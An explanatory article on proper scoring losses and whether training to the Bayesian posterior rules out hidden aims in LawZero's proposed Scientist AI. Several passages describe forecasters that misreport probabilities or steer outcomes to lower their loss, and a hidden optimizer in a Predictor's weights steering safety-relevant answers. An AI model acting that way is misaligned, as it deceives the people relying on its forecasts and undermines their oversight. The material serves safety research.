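# Whether minimizing a proper scoring loss pins a network's internal criteria to the true posterior

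## Proper scoring losses, posteriors and internal criteria

A proper scoring loss is a penalty on probability forecasts that is lowest on average when a forecaster reports the true probabilities. Meteorologists devised such penalties to grade weather forecasts, economists use them to elicit people's beliefs, and machine-learning researchers train neural networks by minimizing them. In AI safety, they are now part of an argument about hidden aims. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, want to build a highly capable predictor called Scientist AI and train it on a loss whose only minimum is the exact Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a stated prior and a fixed body of data. They argue that a network at that minimum has no room for goals of its own. Critics answer that the loss measures only a network's answers and so doesn't determine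 how the network arrives at them.

### Forecasts and strict propriety

A forecast is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of an event. For a yes-or-no event, it is a single number, the probability of "yes". A scoring loss, which statisticians usually call a scoring rule, assigns a penalty based on the forecast and the actual outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that dishonest forecasters could not exploit.

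Write S(q, y) for the penalty on forecast q when outcome y occurs, and S(q, p) for the average penalty when outcomes occur with true probabilities p. The loss is *proper* if

S(p, p) ≤ S(q, p) for every p and q,

and *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when q = p. Under a proper loss, in the phrase of *Proper local scoring rules* (2011), "honesty is the best policy".

Many sensible-looking penalties fail this test. Absolute error, for example, is the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). When the chance of rain is 0.36, a forecaster who honestly reports 0.36 has an average error of 0.46. One who reports 0 has an average error of only 0.36, so the penalty rewards false confidence. The qualifier "strictly" also matters. A loss that gives every forecast the same penalty is technically proper, because no forecast scores better than the honest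 one, but minimizing it doesn't favor any forecast.

### Why the minimum is unique

The logarithmic score charges −log q(y), the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, someone who put rain at 0.9 pays 0.11 if it rains and 2.30 if it stays dry. The average penalty is −Σ p(y) log q(y), where the sum runs over outcomes. Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log p(y) splits it in two:

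S(q, p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)].

The left-hand sum is the entropy of p. It measures how unpredictable the event is, and even a perfect forecaster incurs this penalty. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q), which measures how far the forecast q is from the true distribution p. The forecaster controls only q, so the only way to lower the average penalty is to lower the divergence.

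It remains to show that the divergence reaches zero at one point only. For any positive number t, log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Set t = q(y)/p(y), multiply through by p(y), and sum over every outcome that can occur:

−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [q(y)/p(y)] ≤ Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

So the divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only if q(y) = p(y) for every outcome that can occur. Those probabilities sum to one, so q must assign zero to every other outcome and therefore equal p, which proves that the loss is strictly proper.

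The average Brier score, where the score is (q − y)² for a yes-or-no event, also has two parts: p(1 − p), which the forecaster cannot change, and (q − p)², which is zero only at q = p. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) lists these terms as the score's entropy and divergence. In the rain example, where the true chance is 0.36, a forecast of 0.5 has an average Brier loss of 0.250, compared with 0.230 for a forecast of 0.36. Under the logarithmic score, the average losses are 0.693 and 0.653. The *excess loss* is the difference between a forecaster's average loss and the lowest possible average. Under the logarithmic score, it is exactly the KL divergence.

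A neural network makes a separate forecast for each input, so its expected loss is an average of these entropy-plus-divergence sums over inputs. The average reaches its minimum only if the divergence is zero for every input with positive probability. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general theorem that, for a strictly proper loss, the minimizers are the forecasts that match the true distribution of the outcome given the input, except possibly on a set of inputs with total probability zero. They also point out that strictly proper losses agree on little besides the best forecaster. Two such losses can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, however much data one collects.

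### Priors, posteriors and a coin

One can work out every right answer in a small example by hand. A coin is either fair or biased, and a biased coin lands heads 3/4 of the time. Before any flips, each possibility has probability 1/2, which is called the *prior*. Someone flips the coin four times and wants to know how likely it is that the coin is biased.

By Bayes' rule, the *posterior* probability of a hypothesis is its prior probability times the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, rescaled so that the posteriors of all the hypotheses add up to one. A particular sequence of four flips with k heads has probability (1/2)⁴ = 16/256 under the fair coin and (3/4)^k × (1/4)^(4−k) = 3^k/256 under the biased coin. The equal priors cancel, so the odds of "biased" against "fair" are 3^k/16 and the posterior probability of "biased" is 3^k/(16 + 3^k).

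| Heads in four flips | Odds of "biased" | Posterior for "biased" | Fair coins per 512 trials | Biased coins per 512 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 0.06 | 16 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/16 | 0.16 | 64 | 12 |
| 2 | 9/16 | 0.36 | 96 | 54 |
| 3 | 27/16 | 0.63 | 64 | 108 |
| 4 | 81/16 | 0.84 | 16 | 81 |

The last two columns give the expected number of times each case occurs in 512 repetitions of the procedure, each with a freshly drawn coin. On average, two heads turn up in 150 of the trials, and the coin is biased in 54 of those, a fraction of 0.36 again. The order of the flips doesn't affect the posterior, so the sixteen possible sequences give only five posteriors.

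A posterior over hypotheses also gives probabilities for other questions, such as whether a fifth flip will land heads. This probability, called the posterior predictive, is the average of the two coins' probabilities of heads, weighted by the posterior. It is 0.59 if two of the first four flips were heads and 0.71 if all four were.

In this debate, the *true* posterior means the exact result of Bayes' rule for a stated prior and dataset. It can still be wrong about the world. A fair coin has a one in sixteen chance of landing heads four times in a row, and when it does, the true posterior puts 0.84 on "biased". If the coin actually lands heads 60% of the time, both hypotheses are false, but the posterior still divides all its probability between them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call their design "honest", meaning that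 its outputs track the posterior and are not skewed towards answers with a preferred effect. An honest system in this sense can therefore be wrong too, and they accept that the posterior can be mistaken when the prior is bad, the data are thin or the hypotheses leave out the truth.

### Amortized inference

The posterior over two hypotheses is easy to compute, but Scientist AI is meant to weigh something closer to every theory that can be written down, with a prior that falls exponentially in the number of bits needed to state the theory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with wet grass. It is easy to estimate how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained. Estimating how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet requires adding up all the other ways grass gets wet, including snow, sleet and a neighbour's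 sprinkler. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of things left unstated, and the exact sum is infeasible to compute for any realistic set of theories.

*Amortized inference* replaces the sum with a neural network that outputs posteriors directly. *Posterior SBC* (2025), a paper on checking such methods, divides the work into training and inference. In training, a program generates artificial pairs of hypothesis and data from the probabilistic model, and the network learns from them. In inference, the network takes a new dataset and returns an approximate posterior, typically in well under a second. The name comes from accounting because, as *Amortized Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2024) explains, the many quick answers that follow make up for the heavy computation of training.

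To train the network on the coin example, a program picks a fair or a biased coin with equal probability and flips it four times. The network receives the four results and outputs a probability for "biased". The program then applies the logarithmic score, using the kind of coin it picked as the outcome, and adjusts the network's weights to lower the penalty. Nobody computes a posterior during training, but 36% of the simulated trials with two heads involve a biased coin, so 0.36 is the true probability in the sense that strict propriety requires and the only output that minimizes the expected loss on those trials. The same holds for each of the other rows of the table. A network with all five numbers right has an expected loss of 0.570, the lowest that a network of any size can reach, while one that ignores the flips and always answers 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.693. *ALINE* (2025), which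 uses a network of this kind to guide data collection, states the general result that minimizing the logarithmic loss over simulated pairs minimizes the KL divergence between the true posterior and the network's approximation.

The loss pushes the network towards the posterior of its simulator, which depends on the designers' choice of prior and data. If the program picked fair coins nine times out of ten, the same network and loss would have a different optimum, and the right answer for two heads would drop from 0.36 to 0.06. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) states that its own network approximates the Bayes rule of its training simulator, not a universally best rule.

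### Scientist AI

Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, and the organisation plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Its design centres on the *Predictor*, a network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with 0.05 as the output. Most text enters the training data only as a record that somebody made a claim. Whether the claim is true becomes a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that the system infers because it helps to explain the data. A second component, the *Explainer*, proposes latent statements relevant to a question, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities and can average over them to improve its answer. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson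 and colleagues, says the Explainer may be creative, even misleading, because the Predictor is neutral and checks what it produces. LawZero first intends to use the system as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI system's action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The formal safety case covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) expressly excludes human misuse, isolated honest mistakes and larger agents built on top of the Predictor.

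### What a loss might fix

An *internal criterion* is any quantity that a network computes internally and uses to rank, keep or drop candidate hypotheses before it answers. For example, a network that turns four coin flips into a probability such as 0.36 might count the heads, compute the odds 3^k/16 and use them to weigh the two coins. The odds would then be an internal criterion. A network that stored sixteen answers, one for each sequence of flips, could give identical outputs without computing the odds.

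The difference is harder to dismiss with a vast space of theories than with two hypotheses, because no network can examine every theory and something in its computation has to determine which ones get attention. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to mapping mountains with only an altimeter. A good theory that the search never reaches may end up with too little probability. In Scientist AI, part of this selection is visible because the Explainer writes its proposals in ordinary language. The rest happens in weights and activations that are hard to read. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a remaining worry that an optimizer inside the Predictor's weights could produce coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

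The score itself could be such a criterion. Hudson (2025) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a network might learn to search over possible forecasts and output the one with the best expected score. If forecasts cannot influence outcomes, strict propriety guarantees that this search ends at the honest forecast, so its output matches that of a direct calculation of the posterior. The two outputs can differ once forecasts affect outcomes. Hudson imagines a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. For a certain type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which keeps the outcome predictable by withholding the care but produces the highest mortality. A network that searched for good scores could output this forecast, even though its outputs on data where forecasts had no effect would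 have been indistinguishable from the posterior.

We can ask whether the loss fixes the *function* a network computes, meaning the probability it returns for each input. A separate question is whether it fixes *how* the network computes that function, including the criteria by which it sorts hypotheses along the way. The entropy-plus-divergence formula depends on the network only through its outputs. Strict propriety therefore directly constrains the function, but a conclusion about the internal computation needs a further argument.

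## Which training losses have the posterior as their only optimum

Under a strictly proper loss, a network at the training optimum outputs the true distribution of the outcome given the input. This is the posterior for a stated prior if a program simulates the outcomes from that prior, but if the outcomes come from real-world records, it is the distribution in those records. Generative flow networks also reach the posterior, but they train without outcomes to score. LawZero has stated what the loss for Scientist AI must achieve but has not yet written one down.

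| Loss | What training samples | What the loss penalizes | Where it is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss on simulated pairs | A hypothesis from the prior, then data from that hypothesis | Low probability for the hypothesis, given the data | The posterior |
| Log loss on real records | Records from the world | Low probability for what the record contains | The frequencies of the source |
| Trajectory balance | Hypotheses that the network builds step by step | A mismatch between how often the network builds a hypothesis and its prior times its likelihood | The posterior |
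| LawZero's Requirement 3.34 | Left open | Left open | The posterior, by stipulation |

### Log loss on simulated pairs

In the coin example, 54 of the 150 trials with two heads involved a biased coin, which made 0.36 the best answer. The same reasoning works for any prior and any kind of data. Let h be a hypothesis and D a dataset. A program draws h from the prior P(h), draws D from P(D | h), and charges the network −log q(h | D). The expected loss is

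−Σ P(h) P(D | h) log q(h | D),

where the sum runs over all hypotheses and datasets. The probability of a pair is also P(D) P(h | D), because one can equally well start with the data and ask which hypothesis produced them. With this substitution, the expected loss becomes

Σ P(D) [−Σ P(h | D) log q(h | D)],

where the outer sum runs over datasets and the inner one over hypotheses. The bracket is the average logarithmic penalty for forecast q when the outcomes follow the posterior P(h | D). It therefore equals the entropy of the posterior plus the KL divergence from the posterior to q. The total is lowest only if q(h | D) = P(h | D) for every dataset that the program can generate. Researchers call this training method *neural posterior estimation*.

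Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, apply the loss to a different quantity, the prediction of a hidden label. Their program draws a task from a prior, generates labelled examples from it and hides one label. The network receives everything else as input, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the hidden label. By the same algebra, the optimum is the posterior predictive, if some setting of the network's weights can express it. They call the trained network a *prior-data fitted network*. With coins, the hidden label could be the fifth flip, and the best prediction after two heads in four would be 0.59.

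*Causal Foundation Models* (2026) explains that a network of this kind goes directly from a dataset to a prediction and outputs no probabilities for the hypotheses themselves. At the optimum, its predictions match those obtained by weighting each coin by its posterior probability and averaging, but the loss doesn't measure whether the network computes those weights.

Müller and colleagues measured how close training can bring a network to the true posterior. They began with Gaussian processes, models of random curves whose posterior predictive has an exact formula. The network's averages and confidence bands were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the match improved with training on more simulated datasets. They then made properties such as the smoothness of the curves uncertain too, which leaves no exact formula. Their network still got a better log loss than two standard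 approximations and ran more than 200 times faster than either.

*Thompson Sampling using Prior-fitted Diffusion Transformers* (2026) warns that a network trained with squared error learns only the average of the posterior. Suppose the coin network has to estimate the coin's chance of heads, which is either 0.50 or 0.75. After two heads in four flips, squared error is lowest at 0.59, a value that neither coin has. The optimum would also be 0.59 if the coin were certain to have a 0.59 chance of heads, so it doesn't show how uncertain the posterior is. For yes-or-no questions, the average does give the whole posterior, because the average of a variable that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, which is why the Brier score is strictly proper.

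### Log loss on real records

Developers also train language models with log loss, but on real text. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The entropy-plus-divergence formula applies again, with the source of the text in place of the simulator, so the optimal probability for each word is the frequency with which it follows the preceding text in that source. If 8% of writers complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", the optimal probability for "Sydney" is 0.08, and giving it zero because it is false would raise the loss.

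Any corpus is a finite sample from its source, and the loss on that sample is lowest when the predictions match the sample's own frequencies. If we fit a single probability of heads to four heads in a row, log loss is lowest at 1.00, whereas the posterior over the two coins gives a 0.71 chance of a fifth head.

This loss also leaves open anything the records do not show. Suppose a diary mentions rain on 70% of days, with each day independent of the others. On one account, it rains on 70% of days and the diarist is always right. On another, it rains on 40% of days, and the diarist records rain on all of those days and on half of the dry ones, which adds another 30%. Both accounts give the next entry a 0.7 chance of mentioning rain, so both have an expected loss of 0.611. But when the diary mentions rain, the chance that it really rained is 1 on the first account and 0.57 on the second. A longer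 diary would not help distinguish them, because their expected losses would still be equal.

The posterior is still unique in this case, because the prior fixes the relative probability of the two accounts. Under a prior that halves with every extra bit, an account that takes ten fewer bits to state starts out about 1,000 times as probable as the other. Since both accounts fit the diary equally well, the ratio stays at about 1,000 after any number of entries. Only another kind of record, such as readings from a rain gauge, could provide evidence for one account over the other.

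Scientist AI depends heavily on this kind of inference because it has to judge whether the claims in its data are true. Bengio and colleagues expect this inference to favor true claims because one fact can explain many people's reports more briefly than a separate story about each speaker. They present this as an assumption that needs testing, and they accept that their framework cannot distinguish some causal models, such as one in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds and its reverse.

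### Trajectory balance

We can often compute the prior times the likelihood for a single hypothesis, even when summing it over all hypotheses is infeasible. *Generative flow networks* (GFlowNets) use this fact. A GFlowNet builds a hypothesis in steps, such as by adding causes to a list one at a time, and learns to produce each finished hypothesis with probability proportional to a *reward*. If the reward is the prior times the likelihood, a correct GFlowNet samples from the posterior.

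In reinforcement learning, a system usually learns to get as much reward as possible. A GFlowNet instead learns to give each answer with probability proportional to its reward. After two heads in four flips, a system that maximized the reward would always answer "fair", while a correct GFlowNet answers "fair" 64% of the time and "biased" 36% of the time.

Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed a loss for this purpose. (The second author is Emmanuel Bengio, and Yoshua Bengio is a co-author.) A *trajectory*, τ, is a full sequence of steps that ends in a finished hypothesis x. The loss uses four quantities:

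- R(x) is the reward, here the prior times the likelihood.
- F(τ) is the probability that the network takes exactly these steps.
- B(τ | x) is the network's estimate, given that it ended at x, of the probability that it got there by these steps.
- Z is a single learned number, which should end up equal to the total reward of all hypotheses.

The loss on one trajectory is

L(τ) = (log [Z F(τ) / (R(x) B(τ | x))])².

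It is zero exactly when Z F(τ) = R(x) B(τ | x). Suppose this holds for every trajectory, and add up both sides over all the trajectories that end at x. On the left, the sum is Z times q(x), the total probability that the network produces x. On the right, the backward probabilities of all the routes to x add up to one, which leaves R(x). So Z q(x) = R(x). Adding this up over all hypotheses shows that Z is the total reward, since the q(x) sum to one. Therefore

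q(x) = R(x) / Σ R(x′),

which is Bayes' rule. For two heads in four flips, the rewards are 1/2 × 16/256 = 0.0313 for "fair" and 1/2 × 9/256 = 0.0176 for "biased". Their sum is 0.0488, and dividing by it gives 0.64 and 0.36.

No outcome appears in this loss, so the uniqueness of its optimum doesn't come from strict propriety. The two approaches are still related. Whitammer and colleagues show that, if the backward probabilities are fixed and the network trains on its own samples, the average gradient of the loss is proportional to the gradient of a KL divergence. This divergence runs from the network's distribution to the target, the reverse of the order in log loss. Both divergences are zero only at the target, but they can rank imperfect networks differently.

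Zero loss fixes the probabilities a GFlowNet assigns to final explanations, but not necessarily the probabilities of the steps that produce them. Suppose the grass is wet and the posterior is 0.5 for rain alone, 0.3 for a sprinkler alone and 0.2 for both. The GFlowNet names one cause, then either stops or adds the other. In one solution with zero loss, it names rain first 60% of the time and reaches "both" equally often in either order. In another, it names rain first 68% of the time, and 90% of its routes to "both" start with rain. Both solutions give the final explanations the same probabilities. Whitammer and colleagues note that the loss can have such alternative solutions whenever several routes lead to the same object, and that fixing the backward probabilities in advance leaves only one.

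The proof also needs zero loss on *every* trajectory. There are usually far too many to check, so training uses a sample, as *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) explains. A network may never try some good hypotheses. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) addresses this by training further networks on the reward that earlier ones missed.

### LawZero's Requirement 3.34

Bengio and colleagues do not commit to any of these losses. They write P_n for the posterior after conditioning on the n records in the training data, and Q for the Predictor, which assigns a probability to every query in a fixed list. Their Requirement 3.34 states that training must minimize an objective J with

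J(P_n) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Q other than P_n.

They add that if J approaches its minimum along a sequence of Predictors, the Predictors' answers must approach those of P_n on each query. The loss therefore cannot get arbitrarily close to zero with answers quite different from P_n's.

One J with these properties is a sum, with positive weights, of the squared differences between Q's answer and P_n's answer on each query. But computing this J requires the posterior, and anyone who had the posterior would not need the network. The requirement only helps if some J with the same minimum is feasible to compute, and Bengio and colleagues do not construct one.

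The existing losses are hard to apply at this scale. A program that simulated whole worlds from a prior over all theories would practically never generate the actual training records, so log loss on those simulations would put almost no weight on them. Trajectory balance can work with a fixed dataset, but it requires the likelihood of that dataset under each theory. Computing that likelihood means summing over everything the theory leaves unstated, which is the same kind of sum that made exact inference infeasible.

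Bengio and colleagues describe some of J's structure. They want it to be a weighted average of losses on individual queries, with a guaranteed share of the weight on queries about harm. Such an average can only have a unique minimum if every query gets some weight, because answers to a query with no weight do not affect the loss. They also describe a two-part design for J that they consider sufficient to keep the consequences of deployment out of the training signal. The first part fits explanations to past data, and the second extends those explanations to predictions about the future. A "stop-gradient", which makes the training software treat a quantity as a constant, prevents errors in the second part from changing the explanations in the first.

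*Latent Coherence* (2026), an outside study of language models' probability judgments, reports that LawZero's objective also penalizes inconsistencies among the probabilities of latent statements, and that current frontier models receive no such training. Consistency alone would not single out the posterior. For example, someone who ignores the four flips can give "biased" a probability of 0.5 and a fifth head a probability of 0.625, and these numbers are consistent with each other. To rule them out, the objective must also penalize disagreement with the data and the prior.

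### Questions that have no posterior

Even a well-designed loss cannot have a unique optimum on a question that has no unique answer. The posterior probability of y given x is a ratio:

P_n(y | x) = P₀(x, y and D_n) / P₀(x and D_n),

where P₀ is the prior and D_n the training data. If the prior gives the combination of x and D_n no probability at all, the ratio is 0/0. In the coin example, one could ask how likely a fifth head is if the coin has heads on both sides. The prior gave such a coin no probability, so Bayes' rule provides no answer, and any number is as good as any other.

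Bengio and colleagues say that the posterior is uniquely defined when P₀(x and D_n) is greater than zero, and Müller and colleagues attach a similar condition to their result. A self-contradictory question violates this condition, as does a question that supposes a recorded experiment came out differently, because the posterior treats the record as certain. Requirement 3.34 covers every query in the list, so the designers must either keep such questions off the list or set their answers by convention.

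### Forecasts that change their outcomes

The other condition is that a forecast must not affect the event it predicts. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956 and that most later work on scoring rules has relied on it. A forecast that influences its outcome is called *performative*. An example is a patient's risk estimate at a hospital that gives extra care to patients above a 70% risk threshold.

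A simpler example shows that the proof of strict propriety breaks down when the forecast affects the outcome. A newspaper publishes the probability q that a new restaurant will survive its first year. Optimistic forecasts attract diners, so the restaurant's actual chance of survival is 0.3 + 0.5q. Only a forecast of 0.6 is accurate, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Its expected Brier loss is 0.240. A forecast of 1 has a lower expected loss, 0.200, even though the restaurant then has only an 80% chance of surviving. Expected logarithmic loss is also lowest at an inaccurate forecast, about 0.82, for which the actual chance of survival is 0.71.

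The expected loss is still entropy plus divergence. In the original proof, the entropy was constant because the forecaster could not affect the event. Here, raising the forecast above 0.6 makes survival more predictable, and the fall in entropy outweighs the rise in divergence. Both scores are strictly proper, but they now have different best forecasts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) found the same incentive to manipulate events in a general model of yes-or-no forecasts.

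When a forecast affects the outcome, there may be no correct forecast. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast correct if it matches the distribution of outcomes that results from making it. In their simplified epidemic, policymakers impose social distancing whenever the predicted probability of many infections exceeds 1/2, and distancing always keeps infections low. Any forecast above 1/2 therefore leads to few infections and any other forecast leads to many, so no forecast is correct. There can also be several correct forecasts. If a bank fails exactly when people expect it to, then forecast failure probabilities of 0 and 1 are both correct.

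*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a forecast's influence on a yes-or-no event is bounded, one can design a score whose best forecast is as close to accurate as desired. It also proves that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. In the paper's simulations, the errors were often larger than 5–10%.

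A forecaster could also make forecasts conditional on how people respond. In the epidemic example, the forecaster would give one probability of many infections if people distance and another if they don't. These probabilities do not depend on the forecast, so Boeken and colleagues can prove that exactly one correct answer exists. But they show that ordinary proper scores generally fail to elicit it.

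Hudson gives an example in which a forecaster lowers its expected loss by misreporting a probability. A manager wants a project to succeed and has two plans, one with a 50% chance of success and one with a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both numbers honestly, the manager picks the first plan, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic loss is 0.693. If the forecaster instead gives the first plan a 20% chance and reports honestly on the second, the manager picks the second. The false report is then never tested, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.562 because the second plan's outcome is more predictable.

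Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each by how much better it does than the others. A more predictable outcome then benefits them all equally, so a forecaster gains nothing by steering the manager towards it. In the formula, subtracting one forecaster's loss from another's cancels the entropy and leaves only the divergences.

### Treating released predictions as interventions

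Bengio and colleagues address the problem by separating the Predictor's estimate from the number the system publishes. They represent each published prediction as an event in the world and train the Predictor to answer questions of the form "How likely is y if the system publishes the number q?" Publishing q counts as an intervention, so it can change the probabilities of later events but is not evidence about earlier ones. For the restaurant, the right answer is 0.3 + 0.5q, assuming the Predictor has enough evidence to work this out. The question is not circular because each value of q has its own answer.

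The training data stay fixed throughout a run, and no training signal may pass back through the released predictions, so the Predictor cannot lower its loss by making the data more predictable. If the developers later observe the effects of its predictions, they can add those observations to the dataset for a new run, which has its own fixed posterior.

The circularity returns only when the system has to choose a number to publish. The *Scaffold*, ordinary software around the Predictor, makes this choice. It looks for a value of q that the Predictor would still give if q were published, which is 0.6 for the restaurant. If there are several such values, the Scaffold chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. If there are none, it can publish a value that comes close or publish nothing. Publishing nothing would be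 better in the epidemic example, because even the closest value, 0.5, is wrong by 0.5.

This reply gives the loss a well-defined target again, at least in theory. However, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their formal language does not yet include questions about interventions, and they leave that extension to future work. Read strictly, the uniqueness in Requirement 3.34 therefore does not yet cover the questions this reply depends on.

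It is also unclear whether a trained network would maintain the separation. Hudson points out that in the hospital example, gradient descent would swing back and forth across the threshold instead of settling on the best-scoring forecast of 70%. But a network could come to exploit its influence in other ways. It could learn to search for high-scoring forecasts, developers or markets could favor models whose published forecasts scored well, or a network trained on historical data could behave differently once its forecasts affected events. LawZero's rules forbid developers to select models by their results after deployment, but a well-defined target does not rule out the other possibilities, which depend on what the network has learned. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data, so that the Predictor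 learns how such influence works.

### The posterior and the truth

A Predictor with zero loss matches P_n, which can differ from the true distribution. Bengio and colleagues call this unknown distribution P*, and it governs both what happens in the world and which facts end up in the dataset. More computing power can bring Q closer to P_n but does not change P_n. Bringing P_n closer to P* requires more informative data or a better prior.

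For data to have this effect, Bengio and colleagues assume that at least one of the theories under consideration is correct and that the growing dataset eventually contains all the evidence observation can provide about which one it is. When no theory is correct, more data can raise the posterior probability of a false one. This happens with the coin that actually lands heads 60% of the time. The posterior for "fair" is 0.97 after 60 heads in 100 flips. After 120 heads in 200 flips, it is 0.999, and the predicted chance of heads is almost exactly 0.50.

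A forecaster who minimized log loss on the real flips would instead approach 0.60, with an expected loss of 0.673 on each new flip, compared with 0.693 for the posterior. A network could therefore reach the exact minimum of LawZero's objective and still predict the coin less well than someone using the observed frequency of heads. Scientist AI's very broad prior makes such a failure less likely, but a finite dataset can still leave the posterior far from the truth.

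The safety argument also relies on P_n, because Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous Predictor using the probability of harm under the posterior. They say their theorems do not settle whether P_n captures the relevant hazards. They also exclude cases in which somebody designs the prior or selects the data so that the posterior itself steers events towards harm. A Predictor at the training optimum would reproduce such a posterior exactly.

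## The argument that an exact posterior leaves no room for hidden aims

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that a network has no room to pursue hidden aims if nobody has rigged the prior or the data and the network reproduces the resulting posterior exactly. In 2026, Bengio and a partly different team gave the argument a more formal basis. Its strongest version has six premises.

| No. | Premise | What it concerns |
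|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every question whose condition has positive probability has exactly one posterior probability. | The posterior |
| 2 | At the training optimum, the network gives that probability as its answer to every question. | Outputs |
| 3 | A network can steer events only by choosing between possible answers. | Outputs |
| 4 | The prior, the data and the class of theories determine the posterior's answers, and nothing else does. | The posterior |
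| 5 | The posterior treats two futures alike if the prior treats them alike. | The posterior |
| 6 | Training starts from a random network and never rewards it for the effects of its answers. | The training process |

If the premises about the posterior and the outputs are true, a network at the training optimum cannot use its answers to pursue an aim. The stronger conclusion that the network has no aims at all is a claim about its internals. Only the premise about training bears directly on that claim, and it describes what training rewards, not what the finished network computes.

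### One answer to each question

If a network's loss were the same for every answer between 0.2 and 0.6 to the question of whether a certain bank will fail this year, the network could answer 0.6 when a panic would serve some aim and 0.2 when calm would. A strictly proper loss removes this freedom. If the posterior is 0.3, for example, an answer of 0.6 adds 0.09 to the expected loss under the Brier score. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues called it critical that each query have only one valid probability, because with several, a hidden process could use the "degrees of freedom" to influence the world.

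They proposed a guardrail to detect and reject questions with impossible conditions, because such questions have no posterior. For self-fulfilling forecasts, they suggested asking counterfactual questions, such as how likely the bank is to fail if someone deletes the system's answer before anybody reads it. People may still read and act on the real answer, but its accuracy no longer depends on what they do. But the imagined situation must not contradict the data.

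This part of the argument covers probabilities, but the system can also return the statements that the Explainer proposed, as a record of its reasoning. Many different sets of statements could support the same probability of 0.3, and some would alarm a reader more than others. LawZero's Requirement 3.34 makes the Predictor's probabilities unique but doesn't cover the wording or selection of explanations. Even with a unique posterior, the choice of explanation could therefore still affect people.

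### No reporting policy

A human forecaster first forms a belief and then decides what to say. Someone who thinks a bank has a 30% chance of failing might say 10% to prevent a panic. Bengio and colleagues chose the posterior as their standard of honesty because it has no such second step, or "separate reporting policy". Once the prior, the data and the class of theories are fixed, Bayes' rule determines the posterior.

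In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compares such a predictor to the laws of physics, which do not favor one state of the world over another. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a network to report what it has learned.) A good simulator of those laws would give the same prediction whether or not anyone liked the result.

The comparison works for the posterior, which is a mathematical function and has no reporting policy. A network whose answers match the posterior could still have one. Hudson's forecaster, for example, chooses what to report by searching for the best-scoring answer, even when that answer matches the posterior.

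### Consequence-invariance

Fornasiere and colleagues describe a goal-directed agent as one that breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. The 2026 safety case by Bengio and colleagues turns this idea into a mathematical test. It uses *shuffles*, which pair each possible world with a counterpart. A shuffle must leave the past as it is, and every event must have the same prior probability as its shuffled version. A Predictor Q is *consequence-invariant* if, for every shuffle σ and every question in its list whose shuffled version is also in the list,

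Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

The Predictor gives the same answer to a question and to its shuffled version. Suppose a lottery machine will draw one of 100 balls tomorrow, and the prior is symmetric across the balls. One shuffle swaps the worlds where ball 17 is drawn with those where ball 62 is drawn, so a question about ball 17 becomes the same question about ball 62. A Predictor that gives ball 17 a probability of 0.02 and ball 62 a probability of 0.01 fails this condition.

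The posterior always passes the test, because shuffling the question never changes it. The posterior probability of y given x is the prior probability that x, y and the data all hold, divided by the prior probability that x and the data hold. Shuffling the question doesn't change the data, because they belong to the past. The numerator therefore becomes the prior probability of the shuffled version of "x, y and the data", which equals that of the original because shuffles preserve prior probabilities. The same reasoning applies to the denominator, so the ratio stays the same.

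The definition also covers losses and training processes, because a half-trained network will almost certainly not be consequence-invariant itself. A loss is consequence-invariant if it gives a Predictor and its shuffled version the same value, and a training process is consequence-invariant if it updates both in the same way. A loss that rewarded networks for bringing about a favored future would not be consequence-invariant, because swapping that future with an equally probable one would change the reward.

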